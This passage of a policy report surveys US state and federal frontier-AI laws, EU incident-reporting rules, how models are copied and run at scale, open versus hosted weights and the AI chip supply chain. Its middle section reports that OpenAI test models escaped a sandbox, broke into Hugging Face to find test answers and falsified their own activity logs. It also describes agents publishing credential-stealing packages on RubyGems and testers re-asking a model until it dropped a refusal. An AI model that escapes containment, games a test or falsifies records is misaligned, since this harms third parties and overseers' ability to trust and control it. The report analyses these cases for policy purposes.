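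Rules on companies can also cover risks that have little to do with any one model's properties. For example, a foreign government might steal a developer's secret training method, an employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems, or the developer might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent both.

The proposal leaves open how strict the duties should be, from publishing information to the constant inspections and operating licences used for nuclear power. It would make even a simple disclosure rule easier to write, because the law would not need to define what counts as a new model. A developer could regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in anything it is training, storing or running.

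A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day) that this would be easy to notice. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models made by companies below the spending threshold, though they argue that the largest developers would still need special rules. The objection matters because a threshold high enough to exempt small companies also exempts any small company that catches up in capability.

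US states have moved towards rules on companies while keeping technical criteria. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for very large models and made developers take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. California then passed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The law treats a company as a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The heaviest duties apply only if the company also has annual revenue above $500 million.

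These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

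New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Illinois' SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

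These laws mostly require companies to write and publish their own safety plans. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its plan, but a weak plan could still pass unless the law sets a standard for the plan.

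A self-regulatory organisation could set such a standard. Under a design in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the organisation's rules would legally bind all frontier developers. A company could appeal to a government agency and then to a federal court. The executive branch is considering such a body. Critics fear that the industry would control it or that its rules would be stifling.

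#### Federal law and the states

Congress could replace the state laws, a step known as pre-emption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act.

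The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) describes a bill with three levels of duties. Any developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents within 72 hours. A company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. About five of the largest companies would come under continuing independent review. Counting spending closes a gap in the earlier draft, which used revenue alone and would have missed a well-funded laboratory with no products.

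The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if only its developer was using it. In return, it would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still regulate deployers and protect children. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that if a court struck down the federal duties, the ban on state rules could survive, because the bill does not tie the two together.

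No federal statute had displaced the state laws by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has opposed every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025 and contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the differences between states to outlast the November elections, though they think the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

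The federal government also restricts some models without such a statute. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models, using criteria it has not specified.

### A break-in during testing

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, and a more powerful model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share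 models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Apparently nobody had told them to do this.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to LawAI, and some falsified the records of their own activity.

Rules on uses barely apply here, because OpenAI was not screening job applicants or treating patients, and no customer had put the models to any use. The law against hacking is more relevant. LawAI sees a reasonable argument that the main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers such cases, but courts would have to decide whether a company intended what its agents did. LawAI wants Congress to extend the statute to developers and deployers who recklessly cause a break-in. Even then, the statute would punish break-ins after the fact, without requiring anyone to report them.

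The downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour helped somewhat, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, though only after the agents were inside. The case fits less well with their expectation that a badly behaved system would fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions. OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during the test, which was supposed to be the safe setting.

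OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office under the EU's rules on models, but it is unclear whether the company had to. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property might cover this incident, and LawAI thinks "property" probably means physical objects. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems and never adapted it to models. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, which is sensible given the purpose of reporting, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

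The more powerful model had not been released, and the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. LawAI argues that the duty still covers the whole incident, including the unreleased model's part, because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the attack. An attack by unreleased models alone might not be covered. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test.

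In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI apparently did not tell the AI Office about the incident. Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own agents. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies to its questions, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

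The state laws cover OpenAI as a company but might still not have required a report. Only SB 53 was in force in July, though all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, which means at least an injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The falsified records make deception easier to argue. Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to establish, and a developer may not be able to judge it without the investigation that a report is supposed to start.

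SB 53 also covers only incidents involving a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI has not published enough to show whether the unreleased model exceeded that threshold. A law that covers the right company can therefore still miss an incident if its reporting duty depends on which model was involved. LawAI recommends that frontier developers report incidents with any of their general models, including those still in training. Reports would be triggered by events a developer can observe, such as a model evading its controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, instead of by judgements about future risk.

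The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours whenever a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. In California, an executive order has directed state officials to recommend changes to SB 53, including a new definition of a critical safety incident that covers cases like the attack on Hugging Face.

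## How one trained model is copied and used at scale

The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on only two models. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow.

### Fixed and marginal cost

A product's fixed cost stays the same however many units are sold, and its marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. For a general-purpose model, training is the main fixed cost, and the marginal cost of an answer is mostly the cost of the inference compute needed to generate it.

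*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes that each H100 chip rents for $2 an hour. At that price, the final training run would cost about $40 million for the earlier hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, all assumed active for simplicity, and 15 trillion training tokens. The whole project would cost several times more, because the developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments.

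Copying the finished model costs almost nothing. Its 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in about eleven minutes.

Each use then costs very little. A 500-token answer, roughly 375 words, takes about 0.05 cents' worth of chip time if the chips run at half their peak speed, and about 0.15 cents' worth at 15 per cent. To pay for the $40 million training run, a developer has to recover four cents from each answer if it sells a billion, but only 0.04 cents if it sells 100 billion. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) compares this to the software business, where companies set low prices to win as many customers as possible.

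### How many copies one cluster can run

When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the model. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 6 in training, because the model makes only the forward pass. For the hypothetical model this gives:

2 × (4 × 10^11) = 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token

A cluster that trained the model in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, must have delivered:

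(3.6 × 10^25) ÷ (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second

About 9,400 H100s at half their peak speed deliver this much. If the same cluster runs the model as efficiently as it trained it, it can write:

(4.6 × 10^18) ÷ (8 × 10^11) ≈ 5.8 million tokens per second

This is enough for about 116,000 copies, each writing 50 tokens per second, which is much faster than anyone reads.

The size of the model doesn't affect the calculation, because a bigger model needs proportionally more compute both to train and to run. In the time a cluster takes to train a model, the same cluster can generate three times as many tokens as the training data contained. A developer that trains on more text in the same 90 days needs a bigger cluster and can then run more copies. Ord cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who estimated "millions" of copies for larger future clusters.

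The weakest assumption is that chips work as efficiently in inference as in training. To write a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory. In the time an H100 takes to read one two-byte parameter, it could do about 590 operations, but a single token needs only two per parameter. A chip that serves one conversation at a time therefore wastes over 99 per cent of its computing capacity. Providers avoid this waste by processing many conversations together, reading each parameter once and using it for all of them. Erdil's simplest formula implies that an H100 reaches full efficiency at about 300 simultaneous conversations.

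A group of chips holds one set of weights and uses it to serve hundreds of people at once, so a "copy" in this calculation means one stream of output, not a separate file.

Real services fall short of full efficiency because they have too few requests at some hours, lose time while chips exchange results, and need extra memory for long documents. At 15 per cent of peak speed, the figure in one of Erdil's examples, the cluster would run about 35,000 copies. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reading a prompt is more efficient than writing an answer and comes close to a chip's top speed.

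The type of chip also makes a large difference to how many copies can run at once. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's own results for coding agents. An H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, supported 1.4 agents at once, and the newer GB300 supported 57.5. At those rates, 9,400 H200s could run about 13,000 agents, and the same number of GB300s could run more than 500,000. Coding agents work differently from a chatbot that writes steadily, so these numbers are only a rough check on the estimate of 116,000.

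The number of copies also falls if each task takes more computation. Ord points out that if a new model needs 100 times as much inference compute per task to reach its best results, the same chips can run only 1 per cent as many tasks on the day it is ready. This would give governments and employers more time to react.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents worldwide on the most capable models. Working day and night, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less compute per agent.

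These figures count hours of work and don't measure its quality. Li and Bye are also unsure whether there will be enough demand for so many agents. But the capacity to run them is growing faster than chip sales alone suggest. It rose 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### The same flaw in every copy

Copies of one model that screen job applications tend to make the same mistake when they get the same application and instructions, whereas human recruiters make different mistakes. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones.

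Suppose three employers each wrongly reject one qualified applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one qualified applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all three. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each employer, that rises to one in ten.

In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out a theory of what happens when employers share a scoring rule. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, the shared rule can look like the best choice to each employer and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would.

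Buying models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers. The study also simulated a labour market in which firms screened résumés with the same or different models, and the results matched theoretical predictions.

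*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any such measurement depends on how often independent models are expected to agree and on which models and questions are compared. For example, some wrong answers tempt almost everyone, so random picking is probably too low a baseline for the 60 per cent figure. This makes it harder to say how much agreement is excessive, but an applicant whom every employer rejects for the same bad reason is harmed whichever baseline is used.

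*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that programmers who get similar code from the same few tools could put the same security vulnerability into the products of several large companies. An attacker who found it once could then exploit it across those products. The risk is plausible, but the paper did not measure it.

A new model also reaches people much faster than earlier general-purpose technologies. Electricity took about 35 years to spread through American industry. People needed only an internet connection to use ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million users two months after its release in November 2022. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models became enforceable more than three years later.

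Central control also speeds up repairs, because the provider of a hosted model can correct every copy at once. It doesn't have to persuade each customer to act, as a carmaker does when it recalls cars with faulty brakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

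### Hosted access and open weights

A provider can do this only while the model stays on its own servers. With hosted access, customers send requests over the internet and receive outputs, but never hold the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can copy, run and alter them.

| Step | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing users | The provider can verify customers and keep stronger models for vetted ones | Anyone can download the model |
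| Handling a request | The provider can refuse it, and can look for suspicious patterns across requests | The developer never sees it, and users can remove any filter |
| Responding to misuse | The provider can suspend the account | There is no account to suspend |
| Fixing a flaw | The provider can patch the model for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies still work |
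| Withdrawing the model | The provider can switch it off | Copies remain on other people's computers |

In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Attackers and defenders make almost identical requests. Vetting users partly solves this problem, because a request to find flaws in a program is less worrying from a vetted security company than from an anonymous account. However, Anthropic decides who counts as a defender, and a small volunteer software project may find it harder to qualify than a large firm.

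Hosted access does not stop all misuse. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks using mostly closed AI models, whose developers keep the weights private. Customers can lie about who they are or divide a suspicious job among several accounts. The provider loses control altogether if someone steals the weights, and a rival can copy part of the model's ability by training on its outputs (distillation).

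When a model's weights are open, the main safeguard left is its training to refuse harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, finds this safeguard weak. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people who hold the weights can often easily reverse this training. Sometimes they can get past a refusal without reversing it, as AISI's testers did when the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of their cyber tasks and they asked again a few times.

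Open weights also have benefits, which AISI acknowledges. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers so that patient data never goes to the developer, adapt the model to its needs, and keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas a hosted model can change after an update. Some safety research requires direct access to the weights. Brian Williamson, in the CEPA article that compares AI with steam and electricity, argues that general-purpose technologies are most useful when they are open and widely accessible, and gives the example of public libraries, which some people opposed at first. The library comparison is less convincing for a model that can carry out an attack than for one that only supplies information.

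Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

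### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of controlling hosted models depends largely on how soon open models can match them. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyber abilities in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. AISI's cyber tests put the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

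The true gap may be somewhat larger. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, which could explain the difference.

A gap of several months can still mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release with open weights later that month. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the most capable US models completed 28.5. Another test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The leading models used 20 of these flaws, on average, to run arbitrary code, while Kimi K3 did not use any of them this way. But Kimi K3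 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and no safeguards stopped it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this is evidence of a threat to small, poorly protected organisations more than to well-defended ones.

AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The time is short. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment with Firefox security fixes that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Published fixes show where the flaws are, and GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each.

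A government that wants to influence an open model has to act before release, because the developer cannot patch or withdraw the copies afterwards. Review before release therefore matters most for open models. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but so far does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

### Falling prices and larger budgets

Running a model costs money even if its weights are free to download. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the hypothetical model needs at least ten of them just to hold its weights. Ord argues that if new abilities depend increasingly on inference compute, open weights will become less useful and less dangerous, and stolen weights less valuable, because whoever has them must still pay for that compute.

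This protection weakens as prices fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

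Prices fell fastest, by 75-fold a year, just after a benchmark score first became possible. Two years later, they were falling 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Prices can also fall because companies sell at a loss.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower decline, of 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the most capable models of the day has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. Together, these results suggest that a new ability is expensive at first but soon becomes affordable to many more people. If a harmful task costs $1 million in inference today and its price follows the 13-fold trend, it will cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two.

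Some of this use will happen on personal computers. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. When someone runs one at home, no provider can notice misuse and no cloud company can cut off access to the chips.

People can also get more out of an existing model by letting it work for longer. In 2026 AISI tested models with increasingly large token budgets. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 per cent of its cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25 per cent. Models completed a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, only with budgets of at least 30 million tokens.

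AISI also estimated that leading models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens could complete cyber tasks that would take a human expert about 2 hours, succeeding 80 per cent of the time. With 50 million tokens, the task length at that success rate rose to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so testing with a fixed token limit increasingly understates what the latest models can do. Extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

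Large token budgets can be cheap. At the prices AISI used, an attempt at the network attack with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

A safety test run on a small budget can miss an ability that a richer user could bring out now, or that an ordinary user could afford to bring out next year. The provider of a hosted model can repeat the test as prices fall, and tighten its filters or limit each account's compute. The developer of an open model has to judge before release what people will be able to do with it once prices fall.

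## Who makes, owns and uses AI chips

All of this computing runs on specialised chips. For the most part, one group of companies makes the chips, another owns them and a third uses them to build leading models, so a government with influence over the makers may have little over the users.

### The supply chain

Nvidia's B300, one of the leading AI chips, combines processors with 288 gigabytes of fast memory in one package. The table shows the path of such a chip from its design to the company that rents it.

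| Stage | What happens | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers plan the chip's circuits | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (US) |
| Lithography machines | A supplier builds the machines that print circuits on silicon | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Fabrication | A factory, or foundry, makes the processors on silicon wafers | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Memory makers stack chips that feed data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
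| Advanced packaging | A packaging plant joins processor and memory | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| Servers | Assemblers build the packages into racks with cooling and networking | Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan), Dell, Supermicro (US) |
| Data centre | An owner supplies the building, power and cooling | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle (US) |
| Cloud customer | A developer rents the chips to train and run models | OpenAI, Anthropic (US) |

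Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a unit used to add up different chips. The leading designers had sold about 20 million in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so Nvidia's share was roughly two-thirds.

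Google began work on its own AI chips, called TPUs, in 2013. Amazon started about three years later, according to Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia's AI Chip Supremacy*. By early 2026 Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips. These are less powerful than Google's or Nvidia's, so Amazon installs twice as many in each data centre. Judging by Amazon, a rich company that can use its own chips needs about a decade to become a large-scale designer.

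A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many chips. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The machine makes this light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser, and guides it with mirrors because glass lenses would absorb it. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and the most advanced cost €320 million to €400 million each, according to *ASML’s Q4 Bookings Double Estimates, Cementing EUV Monopoly with €320–€400M Machines*. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers didn't mass-produce chips with EUV until about 2019. A newcomer might catch up faster because it would know that the method works, but ten years is still a reasonable guess.

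TSMC had 75 per cent of worldwide foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90 per cent for the most advanced chips. By one measure, its rivals have caught up. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* notes that Intel and Samsung both had products made with their newest "2-nanometre" processes on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did.

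But a company with a first product is still far from having a large business. Samsung's share of foundry revenue fell from 10 per cent in mid-2024 to 6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and Counterpoint Research still regards a better yield, the proportion of chips that work, as the key to winning advanced orders. Nenni reports in *TSMC Extends Foundry Lead as AI Chip Demand Surges* that TSMC can charge about 50 per cent more for a 2-nanometre wafer than for one of the previous generation, with no discounts. Customers would hardly pay this if they had an equally good alternative. Even Samsung and Intel will probably need several more years to match TSMC in volume.

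HBM is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor, so that the processor spends less time waiting for data. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent. Samsung had only 15 per cent a year earlier, so an established memory maker can recover quickly, though a newcomer takes longer. SK Hynix began volume production of HBM3E, the main type in use, in March 2024, and China's leading memory maker may do so in 2027.

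TSMC then joins the memory to the processor with a method it calls CoWoS, which sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than an ordinary circuit board. Epoch AI uses industry estimates that TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, about a fivefold increase. Before a competitor could expand like this, it would have to persuade a chip designer to risk expensive processors and scarce memory on an unproven packaging line.

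Server assembly is easier to enter, and an experienced electronics manufacturer could probably do so within a year or two. But assembly still causes delays, as in early 2025, when overheating racks held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months.

A company with enough money can build a large data centre quickly. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, had 100,000 H100s running in Memphis by September 2024. It is now part of SpaceX, whose two Memphis sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. Matching the biggest owners is harder because of how much they spend. The hyperscalers, the largest data-centre companies, spent $156 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which projects $770 billion for the year.

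Most hyperscalers rent out part of their capacity. Epoch AI says Amazon, Microsoft and Google are almost certainly the three largest AI clouds. Smaller providers can depend on very few customers. CoreWeave, for example, got 65 per cent of its revenue in early 2026 from two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Why so few firms remain

High fixed costs favour the company that sells the most. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025 (ASML, *2025 Annual Report*) and reported selling 300 new lithography systems of all kinds that year (ASML, 2026), so its research cost about €16 million per new system. A rival with the same research budget and a tenth of the sales would have to recover almost €160 million from each system.

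Firms also learn by producing, and HBM shows why this matters. Suppose a stack has 12 layers and fails if any one of them is faulty. If each layer has a 90 per cent chance of being good, the whole stack works only 28 per cent of the time:

0.90^12 ≈ 0.28

If each layer's chance of success rises to 98 per cent, the yield rises to 78 per cent. Engineers find these small improvements largely by running a production line and tracing its faults. A newcomer has to do this while selling few good stacks, often to customers who would rather buy from someone else.

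Suppliers further up the chain can be even scarcer. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, but all the optics in its lithography systems come from one, Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, according to an essay on longform.social about ASML's annual report. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, ASML can increase production only gradually, partly because it depends on Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf. A government that paid for a second TSMC would therefore still have to wait for ASML's machines, and a rival to ASML would need another optics supplier like Zeiss.

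### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When market shares are given in per cent, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of 100 equal firms scores 100. Squaring the shares gives large firms much more weight than small ones. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

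For foundries, Counterpoint Research lists TSMC, Samsung, SMIC, UMC and GlobalFoundries, in that order, for the third quarter of 2026:

75² + 6² + 5² + 4² + 3² = 5,711

Smaller firms share the remaining 7 per cent and add at most about 20 points. For HBM, the shares of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron in the second quarter give:

50² + 33² + 18² = 3,913

The HBM figure was 4,762 a year earlier, before Samsung's recovery made the market noticeably less concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 1.8 for foundries and 2.6 for HBM.

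The concentration index depends heavily on how the market is defined. Foundry revenue includes simple chips for cars and televisions, which many firms can make. For advanced chips alone, TSMC's 90 per cent share puts the index above 8,100. A government planning trade policy may care more about countries than companies. Two South Korean companies supply 83 per cent of HBM, so grouping suppliers by country raises the HBM index from 3,913 to more than 7,200.

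The index also doesn't measure whether a buyer can get more of the product. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) scores lower than fabrication, yet AI chip designers have had more trouble obtaining HBM.

Concentrated production gives power to the governments that license exports from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and to the manufacturers, who choose whose orders to fill when they can't fill them all.

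### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of this was its own TPUs. Epoch AI's figures for the others, reproduced on longform.social, are just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle.

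The 71 per cent share is split among five competitors, whereas TSMC holds its 75 per cent alone. The same index is only about 1,300 for ownership, well below the threshold for high concentration. A developer that falls out with Microsoft can go to Amazon or Oracle, but a chip designer has no comparable alternative to TSMC. All five owners are American, however, so ownership is very concentrated by nationality.

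Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so these figures are estimates. Epoch AI uses chip vendors' reported revenue to estimate how many chips of each type they sold, then assigns the chips to owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It attributes all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon (Epoch AI, 2026). Because many inputs are uncertain, it runs the calculation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges and reports the median result.

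Epoch AI uses "ownership" loosely, since outside investors may own part of a data centre that it attributes to a technology company. The data also leave out some chips. The H100-equivalent compares chips by their theoretical peak speed, but two chips with the same peak can perform differently on real work. These limitations are unlikely to overturn the finding that a handful of American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but they make the eight-point rise since early 2024 less certain.

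Cloud owners are useful to a regulator because they can see which customers rent very large clusters and can cut them off. The US government has the most direct authority over these owners. Competition authorities can also examine the contracts that tie AI developers to their cloud providers.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for five frontier developers at the end of 2025:

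| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, in millions | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The evidence behind these numbers varies a lot. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used this figure to estimate the number of chips, based on the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling and the power each one draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the power-based estimate.

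Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity. Because OpenAI competes with Anthropic, Epoch AI allowed for more error. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated how many chips Google owned, subtracted those not yet running, and multiplied the remaining 3.4 million by 46 per cent, its estimate of DeepMind's share. That percentage is partly guesswork, because Google says only that about half its AI compute serves its cloud business, which also runs some DeepMind models for customers.

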